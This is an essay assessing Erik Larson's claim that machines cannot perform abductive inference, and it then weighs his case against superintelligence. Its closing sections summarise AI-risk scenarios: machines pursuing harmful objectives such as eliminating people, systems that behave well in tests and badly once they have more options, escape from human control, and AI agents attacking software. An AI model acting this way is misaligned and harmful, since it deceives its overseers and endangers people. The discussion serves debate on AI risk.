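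Models can detect some surprises without help, as Astra did when its predictions about a game turned out wrong. But a failed prediction in a game is easy to spot because the screen shows something else. A scientist looks at thousands of small discrepancies, most of which are measurement errors, and has to decide which one is worth a year's work. None of the cases in the table tests whether a model can do that. Researchers could test this by giving a model a laboratory's raw records, without a question, and asking experts whether the discrepancies it selects are worth pursuing.

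## Whether a good explanation is enough to count as abduction

Larson can accept that a language model gives good explanations and still deny that it performs abduction. He could say that the model reaches them by some other process, or that its words do not refer to anything. Sceptics often mix these points with the simpler one that machines explain things badly, but each needs different evidence:

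- The failure claim: machines do not produce good explanations.
- The process claim: machines produce good explanations by a process that is not abduction.
- The reference claim: the words in a machine's explanations do not refer to things in the world.

Test scores and discoveries bear mainly on the failure claim. A sceptic who concedes that claim can still hold the other two.

### A stochastic core

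Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, defend the process claim at length. They say that language models are stochastic at the core, meaning that chance and probability drive them, and abductive only in appearance. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. During training, a model learns how likely each token is to follow the ones before it.
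2. It writes by choosing a likely next token again and again, usually with some randomness.
3. People often write down a puzzle and then an explanation, so an explanation is a likely continuation of a puzzle.
4. The model's answer therefore reads like an abduction, though the model has not checked any hypothesis against the facts.

In one of Floridi and colleagues' examples, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model's answer lists a weak battery and thickened engine oil as possible causes, and ends, "Based on your description, the battery is the most likely explanation". A mechanic who said this would have weighed the two causes, but Floridi and colleagues say the model has only learned that people tend to end such answers by picking one. They don't mention that the user gave no description. They also made up the answer, so it illustrates their argument but isn't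 evidence of how models behave.

In another invented example, Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee. The model gives two possible explanations, that he may have slipped on the coffee or may have fainted and dropped the cup, and ranks the slip higher. Floridi and colleagues warn that slipping on a spill is a familiar story and that Bob may have fainted because of diabetes. A person with only the same facts could make the same mistake, so the example shows that the guess is risky, as all abduction is.

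They have a better point about what they call over-abduction, which is offering an explanation when a careful person would ask for more information. Models have invented medical syndromes and cited studies that do not exist. But developers may be able to reduce this fault. When Thagard asked GPT-4 how having a pet had affected his philosophy, it made up a dog. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1 answered that there was no published record of his owning a pet, and only then described what effect one might have had. This was one question, but both models wrote by choosing tokens, so that method does not by itself force a model to invent an answer.

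The argument's main difficulty is in its own account of inquiry. Floridi and colleagues follow the philosopher Hans Reichenbach in dividing inquiry into discovery and justification, and write that "abduction provides the candidate, and induction assesses it". They say that language models "seem to perform only the first part". By that division, models seem to perform abduction but not testing, which Peirce also assigned to induction. Larson says nearly the opposite, that machines have induction and lack abduction.

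Floridi and colleagues can escape this only by insisting that the model merely seems to perform abduction. Their reason is that the process is statistical, but that describes the process at only one level. At a similar level, a brain is made of noisy cells that excite and inhibit one another, and this doesn't mean that people cannot weigh two explanations. To establish that the model isn't performing abduction, someone would have to show that no part of the computation behind each token amounts to proposing and comparing causes.

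### Five objections and how well the replies work

Floridi and colleagues answer five objections, including two from critics who think they give language models too much credit. One of these two is that the models make no inferences at all, so any comparison with abduction treats them as people. Floridi and colleagues reasonably reply that they are only drawing an analogy, and that the resemblance is systematic because the models learned from human explanations.

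The other objection is that model outputs are often incoherent. They reply that better models are more coherent, and that successive GPT models have gained nothing extraordinary except scale and broader training data. The claim about what GPT models have gained was out of date by December 2025, because OpenAI had been training reasoning models by reinforcement learning for more than a year. That training rewards an attempt for reaching the right answer, even if the attempt looks nothing like human writing. The theory that models echo human explanations does not cover that part of the training.

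A third objection is that models sometimes beat people at reasoning tasks. Floridi and colleagues answer that a model may have seen many similar problems, like a student who has memorised worked examples, and that it may fail when the format changes slightly. This answer makes the process claim testable, and the results are mixed. Rewording the WinoGrande sentences lowered every model's score, but GPT-6 Astra did well on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games that did not exist when Floridi and colleagues wrote. They also need to say what kind of success would count against their claim, because no result could refute it if they treat every failure as evidence that a model cannot reason and every success as evidence that it has seen something similar.

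The fourth objection is that abduction requires an understanding of causes, which models lack. Floridi and colleagues concede much of this. They say that people see smoke and infer a real fire, while a model has learned from text that "fire" is a good answer to a question about what caused smoke. They accept that what the model has learned is often enough to imitate human causal reasoning.

One can test whether a model has learned more than an association. Smoke and fire are associated in both directions, but causation runs one way, so the model should recognise that putting out the fire stops the smoke, while fanning away the smoke does not put out the fire. A subtler test uses two causes of one effect. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, a tanker independently washes the street on 10 per cent, and each always wets the street, which nothing else does. The street is then wet on 37 per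 cent of days, so someone who sees it wet should think rain about 81 per cent likely (0.30 divided by 0.37). If they then learn that the tanker came, they should lower that figure to 30 per cent, because the tanker already accounts for the water. Someone who only associated wet streets with rain would have no reason to lower it.

Dettki, Lake and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave people and four language models problems with this structure. The models varied widely, and GPT-3.5's inferences were often nonsensical. All four models predict text, so a bad result for one of them doesn't show that text prediction in general produces bad inferences.

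The last objection is that the analysis covers only models that complete text token by token. Floridi and colleagues reply that GPT-5.1 still does this, since even its hidden reasoning consists of tokens. They add that a future model with a built-in "abduction engine" would prove their point, just as adding a calculator to a language model proves that the model is not a calculator. But a novelist also produces one word at a time, and we can't infer from this how she chooses each word. Adding a calculator shows that a model's own arithmetic is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the model does no arithmetic.

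### Judging a process by what it does

Thagard thinks that models such as ChatGPT make explanatory inferences, and in his draft book he answers several arguments that they know nothing. One argument is that knowledge consists of beliefs, which are like sentences in the head, while a neural network contains only numbers. He replies that brains contain no sentences either. He thinks a large network of neurons can represent the world even though no single neuron does, and that a large network of parameters can too.

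He also argues that ChatGPT is so good at answering questions because it has knowledge. This is itself an inference to the best explanation. Floridi and colleagues instead attribute the good answers to the knowledge of the people who wrote the training text. The two explanations predict the same answers to questions that people have already answered in writing. They differ on new questions, where a model that has only other people's answers should do badly.

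Thagard suspects that training gives a language model something like the constraints in his program ECHO. In his example, if one document in the training data gives Toronto as the capital of Canada, the many that give Ottawa will outweigh it. He calls testing this idea "an excellent project" but has not carried it out. If he is right, language models would be comparing explanations internally, much as ECHO does, which could directly undermine the process claim.

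Thagard does not claim that models think as people do. One section of the book is titled "Generative AI Is a Poor Model of Human Minds and Brains". On the other side of the debate, gary f., a contributor to a mailing list on Peirce, takes a similar position. He accepts that AI has been generating hypotheses for some time, but says it does not do so by the "light of nature", as people do, because it is inorganic. A calculator still adds, although it does so differently from a child counting on her fingers. Likewise, a different process is a problem for Larson's opponents only if the difference matters to the result.

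The writer James Somers goes a little further. According to *When it Comes to AI*, on Cal Newport's website, he defines thinking as using a compressed model of the world to predict what to expect. He does not believe ChatGPT has an inner life, but he writes that "it seems to know what it's talking about", and he counts grasping what is going on as a kind of thinking.

A machine that answers well over a wide range of new questions must be working the answers out somehow, because nobody could build one that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone might say. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible strings of 20 words, which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. This answers a standard objection to judging a process only by its results, which is that a machine could in principle converse well without thinking, by looking up every reply in a table. Ruling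 out pure memory still leaves many possible processes unlike human thought.

Some researchers try to train a model's reasoning as well as its answers. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for a correct hypothesis, for covering the evidence, and for reasoning in the right direction between evidence and explanation. It trains models to generate and select hypotheses, then tests the models on datasets not used in training. This makes it possible to measure whether a model explains properly. But the rewards apply to what the model writes, and a chain of thought can look right without having produced the answer.

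### Larson since ChatGPT

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, 19 months after Larson's book, and did not change his mind. *Why, Despite All the Hype We Hear* (2024), a Mind Matters News essay that appears to be his, says that AI "currently performs the wrong type of inference" and that ChatGPT "drives the point home". It also says that a neural network classifies photographs without knowing what it is classifying, because it is only doing fairly simple mathematics. Yet it accepts that a machine that made the right inferences at the right time would be a thinking machine. By that standard, it would not matter what mathematics the machine used to make them.

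In 2025 Larson reviewed two critical books on AI for the Los Angeles Review of Books. In August he reviewed *Mindless*, by the economist Robert Skidelsky, as Mind Matters News announced in *Erik J. Larson Reviews Sobering Recent Book on AI Shaping Society* (2025). According to Larson, Skidelsky thinks the trouble comes more from the stories people have told about machines than from the machines themselves. That is close to what Larson had called the myth. In October he reviewed *The AI Con*, by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. Bender was one of the researchers who in 2021 called language models "stochastic parrots", because they repeat patterns of words without understanding them.

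Larson's fullest recent statement is *The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now* (Larson, 2026), a post of 6 April 2026 that puts grounding first and causation second. Grounding is whatever connects a word or other symbol to the thing in the world it stands for. Someone who knows no Chinese and looks up a word in a Chinese dictionary finds only more Chinese words, and could keep looking them up forever without learning what any of them means. Larson's example is how the word "cup" comes to refer to the cup on his kitchen table.

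Larson argues that data cannot connect representations to things. Text and labelled images record what people have already interpreted, so they are "already grounded by someone else". A system that learns from them learns only how representations relate to one another. More data only adds representations, and as Larson puts it, "Correlation does not turn into reference by getting bigger". He thinks a system would have to act on the world, see what happens and revise its ideas. It would also need what he calls reference stabilization, the ability to keep a symbol attached to the same thing as circumstances change.

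Larson says that claims about "reasoning" in modern AI don't hold up under questioning about causation. He also criticizes Judea Pearl's causal diagrams because someone must specify the variables in advance, although in his 2021 book he had used Pearl to support his case against machine learning. He made the same complaint about earlier programs for abduction, which also needed a person to supply the list.

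### How much grounding an explanation needs

Larson is right that text alone can leave a word's reference open. If "left" and "right" were swapped in every text ever written, the patterns among the words would be the same with the two labels exchanged, so a model that had only read the texts could not tell which side people call left. But a single photograph with an arrow and a caption would settle it. So a system may need contact with the world, but in some cases very little.

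Larson's description of data also fits photographs less well than sentences. A person writes the caption for a photograph of a cup, but light from the cup forms the image, much as it does on the retina. Many current models learn from pictures as well as text. Thagard expects models' link to the world to become more direct as they learn from robots' cameras and movements, and he mentions that xAI was training its Grok model on data from Tesla cars.

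Thagard also points out that much human knowledge is second-hand. People who have never seen an elephant still know that elephants have trunks, and their word "elephant" still refers to elephants. Larson could answer that these people have seen other animals and have noses of their own, so they can build the idea of an elephant from things they have experienced, while a model trained only on text has no such starting point. This is a serious reply, but it is weaker against a model trained on millions of pictures of elephants.

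Even if the reference claim is true, it may not matter to abduction. Leverrier calculated where Neptune must be from data that other astronomers had recorded and grounded, and others found it in the sky. He knew what a planet was, but that knowledge did not enter the calculation, and a machine that did the same calculation would have given the astronomers the same position.

If a lack of grounding makes a machine's explanations worse, the failures should show up in tests, so Larson's reference claim depends on the failure claim. If grounding makes no difference to what a machine can do, a machine without it could still do the full range of human intellectual work, which is what AGI means. The reference claim might then show that the machine did not mean what it wrote, but not that present methods cannot lead to AGI.

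### Cars, odd containers and infants

Larson says one effect of the lack of grounding is that self-driving cars "don't work". If he means that no car can drive everywhere a person can, he is right. But Waymo has carried paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel since 2020, and now does so in several American cities, so the cars work to some extent. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna say that driverless taxis usually need help from remote drivers. How much this matters depends on how often the cars need help and whether the remote worker steers or only answers a question.

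Self-driving cars are also an odd example for Larson to choose, because they have far more contact with the world than a chatbot does. A self-driving car has cameras, acts, and senses the results of its actions many times a second. If such cars fail because they lack grounding, then seeing and acting are not enough to provide it, and Larson would have to say what else is needed. He might say that the car learned mostly from recordings and does not revise its concepts as it drives, but that would be a narrower complaint about its failure to learn while driving.

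Larson also predicts that a model's performance will degrade in slightly novel physical situations, such as those involving an object balanced in an unusual way or a container with a nonstandard opening. In an invented example, a mug has a sealed top and no bottom. A child who played with it would soon turn it over and use it as a cup, but a system that had learned only what people usually write about mugs might label it useless.

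As Larson states it, the prediction is too weak to test his theory, because people also do worse in unfamiliar situations. His reason for the prediction is a stronger claim, that the system "has no underlying model" that would help. If that were so, an AI model should do no better than chance once familiar associations stopped helping. The nearest evidence is the paired test by Li and colleagues, which includes the car wash question. Every AI model did better than chance on the test, but several did much worse than people. This result is better explained by a patchy understanding of how the world works than by no understanding. But the questions were in words, and a test in which an AI model had to handle real mugs would be fairer to Larson.

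Even an early ChatGPT could deal with some physical situations that seldom come up in text. In Noema's *GPT's Very Inhuman Mind*, someone asks ChatGPT whether computers made of wood would work. It says no, because wood does not conduct electricity. When asked about a conductive hardwood, it says the conductivity would still be far too low. This is only one conversation, and the properties of wood are in any textbook, but the model applied them to an object that does not exist.

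Larson's last example is that infants learn about objects, support and causes from relatively little data, while language models need vast amounts of text. Infants do get far less text, but they get a lot of other data. A child awake for ten hours a day gets about 3,650 hours of sight, sound and touch in a year, received by a brain that evolution has already shaped. The comparison is good evidence that models learn differently from children, which supports one version of the process claim. It is not evidence about what a model can do once it has learned, because a learner that needs more data can still master the subject.

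### The second book

Larson co-wrote his second book, *Augmented Human Intelligence: Empowering Minds in the Age of AI*, with the venture investor Chee-We Ng for MIT Press. It had not come out by 7 October 2026. The announced publication date is 27 October 2026, but Massive Bookshop gives 11 May 2027.

According to Penguin Random House's description of *Augmented Human Intelligence*, the authors want AI to support human judgment instead of replacing it. They say that most leading models "rely on statistical induction at scale" and have no grasp of "meaning, consequence, or purpose". They call this a conceptual mistake as well as a technical limitation, because intelligence comes from interacting with the world, guided by goals, feedback and relevance. The description does not mention abduction.

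The practical proposal does not depend on the theory. A doctor might want a program that suggests diagnoses and leaves the decision to her, whether or not it understands medicine. Floridi and colleagues recommend much the same use, citing Pareschi's *Abductive Reasoning with the GPT-4 Language Model* (2023), in which GPT-4 proposed several accounts of how a crime might have happened. They report that some were new and worth exploring, even if they turned out to be wrong. People who use a model this way rely on it to generate hypotheses, the part of abduction that Larson said machines could not do.

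### What could count against each claim

The failure claim is the easiest to test. Researchers could photograph odd arrangements of objects, ask models and people what will happen next, and then film the result. In science, they could give a model and several experts the same unexplained observations and compare their explanations with the results of later experiments. The broad version of the claim is already false, since models choose explanations in short everyday stories about as well as people do, and they work out the rules of unfamiliar games. So far, no one has refuted a narrower version, that machines do not produce the new concepts behind great theories.

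To test the process claim, researchers would have to look inside a model. If they found one internal state that represented the weak battery and another that represented the thick oil, they could suppress the first and see whether the model switched to the oil and gave reasons that fitted. If it did, that would be evidence that the model was comparing causes. If it kept naming the battery or changed its answer at random, that would support Floridi and colleagues' view.

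Larson says that nobody has a theory of abduction, so he has no description of the process to compare with what researchers find. He could not answer this by pointing out that the training is inductive, as the example of the network that learned to add shows.

Larson's claim about reference is testable if it means what he says about reference stabilization. One could move a cup that someone had put down, turn it over, place an identical one beside it, and then ask a robot to fetch the cup that person put down earlier. The program that GPT-6 Astra wrote for a maze game already had to do something similar in a much simpler world, because it had to keep each symbol matched to the right guard as the guards moved. Larson could say that a game is too simple to count. If he said that no behaviour could count, his claim would no longer set a requirement that engineers could meet or fail to meet.

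### Whether Larson has changed his position

Larson held some form of all three claims from the start. In November 2021 he was already talking about how hard it is to get machines to understand the real world when they do not live in it. That same year, Sue Halpern praised his book in the New York Review of Books for showing a "mismatch between how humans and machines know what they know".

| | Failure | Process | Reference |
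|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 book and talk | Machines cannot follow ordinary stories and conversation | Machine learning is "just automated induction" | Machines do not live in the world they describe |
| 2024 essay | General intelligence is "as elusive as ever" | AI makes "the wrong type of inference" | Networks do not know what they classify |
| April 2026 post | Models do worse in novel physical situations, and self-driving cars do not work | Models learn "statistical regularities over representations" | Nobody has solved grounding |
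| Second book, as the publisher describes it | AI largely ignores human judgment and understanding | "Statistical induction at scale" | No grasp of meaning |

Larson's emphasis has changed, though. In 2021 he argued mainly from types of inference, and his main evidence was that machines could not handle everyday language. In the 2026 post he still says that the systems fail, even though they "can appear uncannily capable", but his examples come from the physical world. That change is sensible, since the old examples no longer work. His discussion of grounding in the post does not use the word "abduction".

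It is reasonable to replace a failed argument with a better one, but this can become a habit, as the title of the blog post *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) suggests. The post lists things that AI supposedly could not do, including understanding cause and effect, and reports that GPT-4 got the common-sense problems mostly right. It then objects that the answers do not follow logically, since a man who ordered a steak might have sent it back and had the fish. That is true, but Larson had said that machines could not draw sensible conclusions that might turn out to be wrong.

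Larson has also changed what he asks for. When he spoke to Farsight, passing a legitimate test of language understanding would have been enough. In his 2026 post, he asks for a system that acts on the world and corrects its ideas based on what happens, and no conversation, however good, could meet that demand.

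## The book's case against superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, quoted in a newspaper column by Mitchell (2019), defines a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every field, including scientific creativity. Such a machine would have to form hypotheses at least as well as people do. Larson therefore concludes that if present methods cannot produce abduction, they cannot produce superintelligence either. This follows if his premises are true.

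Larson also makes a separate argument, without mentioning abduction, against the idea that a machine as clever as a person would soon make itself far cleverer. He presents it in two short chapters (pages 33 to 49), soon after the opening chapter on Turing, *The Intelligence Error*, and more than 100 pages before the chapter on abductive inference.

### Turing's change of mind

Larson traces the myth to a change in Turing's thinking. In Mind Matters' *Hyping AI Hinders Innovation* (2021), he explains that Turing distinguished between ingenuity and insight in mathematics in the 1930s. A mathematician uses ingenuity to carry a proof through and insight to decide which parts of a formal system are worth thinking about. Turing thought that no mechanical procedure supplied insight. By 1950, when he proposed conversation as the test of machine intelligence, he had dropped the distinction. Larson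 infers that Turing had come to see intelligence as only problem-solving, which people could write into programs.

Insight in this sense is close to what Larson calls abduction, since both involve picking out the few possibilities that matter. But Turing may have stopped mentioning insight because he had come to think that machines could have it. In the 1950 paper he also suggested building a machine with the mind of a child and teaching it, which is different from writing intelligence down. The test he chose was open conversation, which is far from a narrow problem. Larson told Farsight that this test "still holds".

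Turing also foresaw the possibility that Larson calls a myth. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Turing's 1951 warning that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do", and his question about where that would leave people. Turing added that people would feel humbled even if they could control the machines, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments.

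### The step Larson rejects

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, explained how machines might leave people behind in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Gizmodo calls his argument "a simple and elegant proof". It goes roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
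2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine could design a better one still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave people far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Larson rejects step 3, which the explosion depends on. According to Shortform's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence Summary*, he argues that nobody has described a mechanism by which a machine's intelligence would lead to self-improvement. He adds that people have human-level intelligence and have never designed anything smarter than themselves.

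This is a fair objection to the claim that a machine only as clever as a person could redesign itself, but Good's argument starts with a machine that is much cleverer. If people built such a machine, it should be able to improve on its own design, because that design would be people's best effort and the machine would be far better than people at building machines. The fact that people have not designed anything smarter than themselves does not count against this, because they did not design themselves and still know little about how their own brains work.

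Larson's objection is more damaging to the assumption that the machine in step 1 will ever exist. People would have to build that machine, which means doing what Larson says they have never done. Good knew this would be hard. He wrote that the designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, which is close to Larson's view that the field lacks a theory. As for the later machines, Good asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?", so Larson can fairly say that Good leaves the mechanism unexplained.

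Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* suggests that because governments and companies compete, their engineers will build ever smarter machines, which are likely to improve themselves by trial and error and by reprogramming their own code. Trial and error can work without anyone understanding the result. Evolution produced human intelligence that way, and AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go far better than the people who built it. A Go program surpasses its makers at only one thing, so Larson is still right that nobody has built a mind greater than a human one. But people can build a machine that has a skill they neither have nor understand.

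Self-improvement would not necessarily lead to an explosion. Suppose a machine takes 12 months to double its own ability, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, so any number of them fit within 24 months. In practice the process would reach some physical limit, but by then the machine might be far more capable than people. Now suppose that each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the one before, because the easy improvements come first. Four doublings then take 12 + 18 + 27 + 40.5 months, or just over eight years, and the fifth takes about another five years. The machine improves itself in both cases, as step 3 requires, but only the first is an explosion. Good gave no reason to expect one rather than the other.

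It is also unclear what it would mean for intelligence to double. Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues that superhuman AI is a myth partly because intelligence has many dimensions, whereas people like Bostrom draw it as a single line. He also says intelligence is only one factor in progress. A machine that could design an experiment in a second would still have to wait for the experiment to finish, which would slow the doublings.

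### AI systems that do AI research

When Larson wrote, nobody could measure how much AI contributed to building better AI. Companies have now begun to try. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, by its own measure, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work. That figure was for August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the figure, so it is far from independent.

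Research does not speed up very much when Claude leads a quarter of the work. If a project takes people 100 days and Claude instantly finishes 26 days' worth of the work, the project still takes 74 days, so research goes about 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half the work to double the pace. The real effect could be smaller, since Claude takes time and people have to check what it does, or larger, since Claude also helps with the work that people lead.

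Other evidence suggests a modest effect. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model, finds no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) found that the feedback loops by which AI speeds up the development of better AI were "not currently strong enough" for runaway growth.

Larson is right that no intelligence explosion has happened, but his complaint that nobody has described a mechanism is out of date. AI systems write code and run experiments, and people use the results to train better systems, which then do more of the work. The loop is weak and includes people, but Claude's share of the work grew quickly in six months.

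A lack of abduction may be what keeps the loop weak. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering on two research questions, but the experts rejected their answers. If machines learn to do everything except choose promising ideas and judge the results, people will become the bottleneck. If those two jobs take up 20 per cent of the time on a project, research could go at most five times as fast, even if machines did the rest instantly. Larson's premise would then explain why there was no intelligence explosion, though AI would still be improving faster than ever before.

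### Kurzweil, Bostrom and the odds

Good's argument became part of the prediction of a technological singularity. Vernor Vinge quotes it in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, along with a conversation in which the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in history. Kurzweil made the idea famous and predicted when it would happen. According to The New Atlantis, he expects machines to surpass people soon after 2029, by analysing all the world's texts and improving themselves exponentially.

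Larson's disagreement with Kurzweil began while he was building language systems. He told Academic Influence's *What the Future Holds for Artificial Intelligence* that futurists were announcing that the problems he worked on were nearly solved, and that he could not see where they got their data. He thinks forecasters mistake success on narrow tasks for progress. In the book, he calls such successes "low-hanging fruit" and says there is "no known path" from them to common sense. His examples are chess and Go programs that cannot play each other's game, and a DeepMind system that mastered Atari games but could not transfer its skill to anything else.

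That was a fair description of game-playing programs, but a single language model can now write software, prove theorems and work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Larson could say that this is a very large collection of narrow skills, and no one has shown that such a collection becomes general intelligence. But he also argued that engineers must largely redesign a learning system for each new problem, which is no longer true.

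Larson's case against inevitability works better against Kurzweil than against Bostrom. Larson says that both men talk "as if human-level AI were inevitable". But in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that human-level machine intelligence had "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by the middle of the century, and that it might come much sooner or much later. He thought superintelligence might follow fairly soon. He did not claim that human-level AI was inevitable, so showing that it may never arrive does not refute him.

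Larson also told Academic Influence that AI either needs "a miracle effectively" or is impossible, and that he could not say which was more likely because there is no prior probability to start from. But that would also leave no basis for assigning a very low probability. By Bayes' rule, a hypothesis given zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. According to Gizmodo, Good gave even the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from any new evidence.

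Even a small chance of disaster can matter if the disaster is bad enough. Newport recounts in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that in the early 2000s, people who worried about threats to humanity began to multiply the chance of a disaster by how bad it would be. By that calculation, a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people is as bad as 80 million certain deaths. Larson could reply that the 1 per cent is made up, and that an equally made-up chance of one in a billion gives only eight expected deaths. This is a strong objection to anyone who claims to have calculated the risk, but equally to anyone who claims to have ruled it out.

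### What Larson thinks the myth does to science

Larson thinks the belief in superintelligence is already doing harm. In *The End of Science?* he takes up Norbert Wiener's complaint about "megabuck science". Wiener wrote in the early 1950s that large military and corporate projects were replacing research by individuals, and that new ideas come from places that value individual minds. Larson says the belief in superintelligence makes this worse, because if machines will soon make the discoveries, there seems little reason to fund people who might have ideas.

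Larson's main example is the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who set out to simulate a brain on supercomputers with about a billion euros of European funding. Larson objects that Markram relied on existing theories of the brain, and that no amount of computing would supply the missing ones. The Human Brain Project, which grew out of Markram's plan, ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

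Larson also told TechTalks that large datasets create "a barrier to entry for start-ups, who don't own the data", and lead to "winner-take-all" markets. TechTalks adds that big technology companies use high salaries to draw researchers away from universities to work on products that need the data those companies hold. In Mind Matters' *Did Alan Turing’s Change of Heart Set AI on the Wrong Path?*, Larson argues that a film studio that chooses projects by what succeeded before will get formulaic films, because a surprise hit does not resemble earlier hits.

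It is hard to tell how much of this harm comes from the myth. Larson considers another explanation, from the science writer John Horgan, that scientists have already made most of the great discoveries. He admits that there is evidence for both views but prefers his own. Companies also have a reason to favour profitable applications whether or not anyone believes in superintelligence. To separate these causes, someone would have to compare fields or countries where the myth is strong with others where it is weak, and Larson does not do this in the chapter.

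Larson's fears for AI research have come true only in part. He warned that the field was profiting from existing methods and discouraging invention, but within four years the same large companies had produced reasoning models, which learn partly from their own attempts. He was right to worry about concentration, since a few companies own the strongest models and outside scientists cannot see their raw chains of thought.

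### Whether a dangerous machine needs abduction

Larson's dismissal of superintelligence rests mostly on his premise about abduction. If that premise is false, a machine might reach general intelligence by present methods, and his only remaining objection would be that nobody has shown it would then improve itself without limit. That objection is a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, but machines might still pass the human level, since engineers could go on improving them in the ordinary way.

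If the premise is true, present methods will not produce superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, but they might still produce something dangerous. Mitchell describes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a machine is given the job of returning carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, and its solution is to reduce the human population to zero. Russell argues that a machine with the wrong objective is dangerous if it is better than people at achieving it.

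Farsight asked Larson about a similar story, in which a machine wipes out humanity to make as many paperclips as possible. He called it a contradiction, because the machine is supposed to have general intelligence, which ought to include common sense, yet it is too narrow to see that nobody wanted this. "Real computer intelligence would realise that it's not intended to wipe us out," he said. Bostrom had answered this objection in 2014, arguing that the machine may well understand what people meant but has no reason to replace the goal they gave it with the one they had in mind.

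Larson also mocks Russell's definition of intelligence as the efficient pursuit of objectives. According to The New Atlantis, he says it covers everything from Einstein's theory of relativity to a daisy turning towards the sun. The definition is a poor account of human intelligence, but it is good enough for an argument about danger, because a machine that was very good at achieving a harmful objective would do the same damage whether or not it counted as intelligent.

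Larson could answer that such a machine would need abduction. People under attack do things nobody predicted, such as cutting the power, changing the passwords, lying and setting traps. A system that had only learned from past cases would fail as soon as they fought back, much as Larson expects a robot to fall over or cause a traffic jam in Manhattan. On this view, real-world planning and persuasion require abduction, and a machine without it would be a nuisance that people could switch off. This is his best answer, and it is probably right about a machine that tried to defeat humanity as a whole.

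But a machine can do serious harm without winning a war or being reliable. If each attempt to break into a computer system has a one in a thousand chance of working, a program that makes 5,000 independent attempts has a better than 99 per cent chance of getting in at least once. Most attempts fail because of something the program did not foresee, and it moves on to the next target. AI agents that were not superintelligent caused real security incidents in 2026.

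Larson accepts part of this, writing in the book that "inductive superintelligence will generate stupid outcomes". In *The End of Science?* he argues that alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, has become urgent because people have rushed "mindless machines" into positions of authority, not because the machines are getting so smart. He mentions self-driving cars and a Google program that labelled a photograph of two Black people as gorillas. Newport takes a similar view of recent events in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, and blames reckless experiments by companies pursuing superintelligence. Both writers describe a real danger, but it does not exclude Russell's, because a machine could be stupid in some situations and dangerously competent in others.

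The book leaves out several arguments for taking the risk seriously. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described one to Clearer Thinking. He argues that because developers train AI systems instead of building them piece by piece, a system can acquire drives that nobody intended. He compares this to the human sweet tooth, which looked harmless while people lived on what they could gather and caused trouble only once they were clever enough to make as much sugar as they liked. Similarly, a system could behave well in every test and badly once it had more options. The argument does not depend on whether the system performs induction or abduction.

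Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it would give to whoever used it, because it would make dangerous technologies easier to create. He says that many people wrongly conclude there is no risk because they find it implausible that a machine would escape human control. Larson mostly objects to that scenario. But a person who wanted to make a weapon could use a program to help with the technical steps and supply whatever abduction the program lacked.

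Bostrom's account of superintelligence also includes kinds that don't require a mind better than a human's. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* explains that, for him, a system could outperform people by being faster or by combining many smaller intelligences, as well as by thinking better. Suppose someone ran 100,000 copies, day and night, of a program as good as one competent programmer. The copies would work as many hours as 420,000 people with 40-hour weeks. No copy would be smarter than a person or need to design a better mind, but together they could look for flaws in the world's software faster than anyone could repair them.
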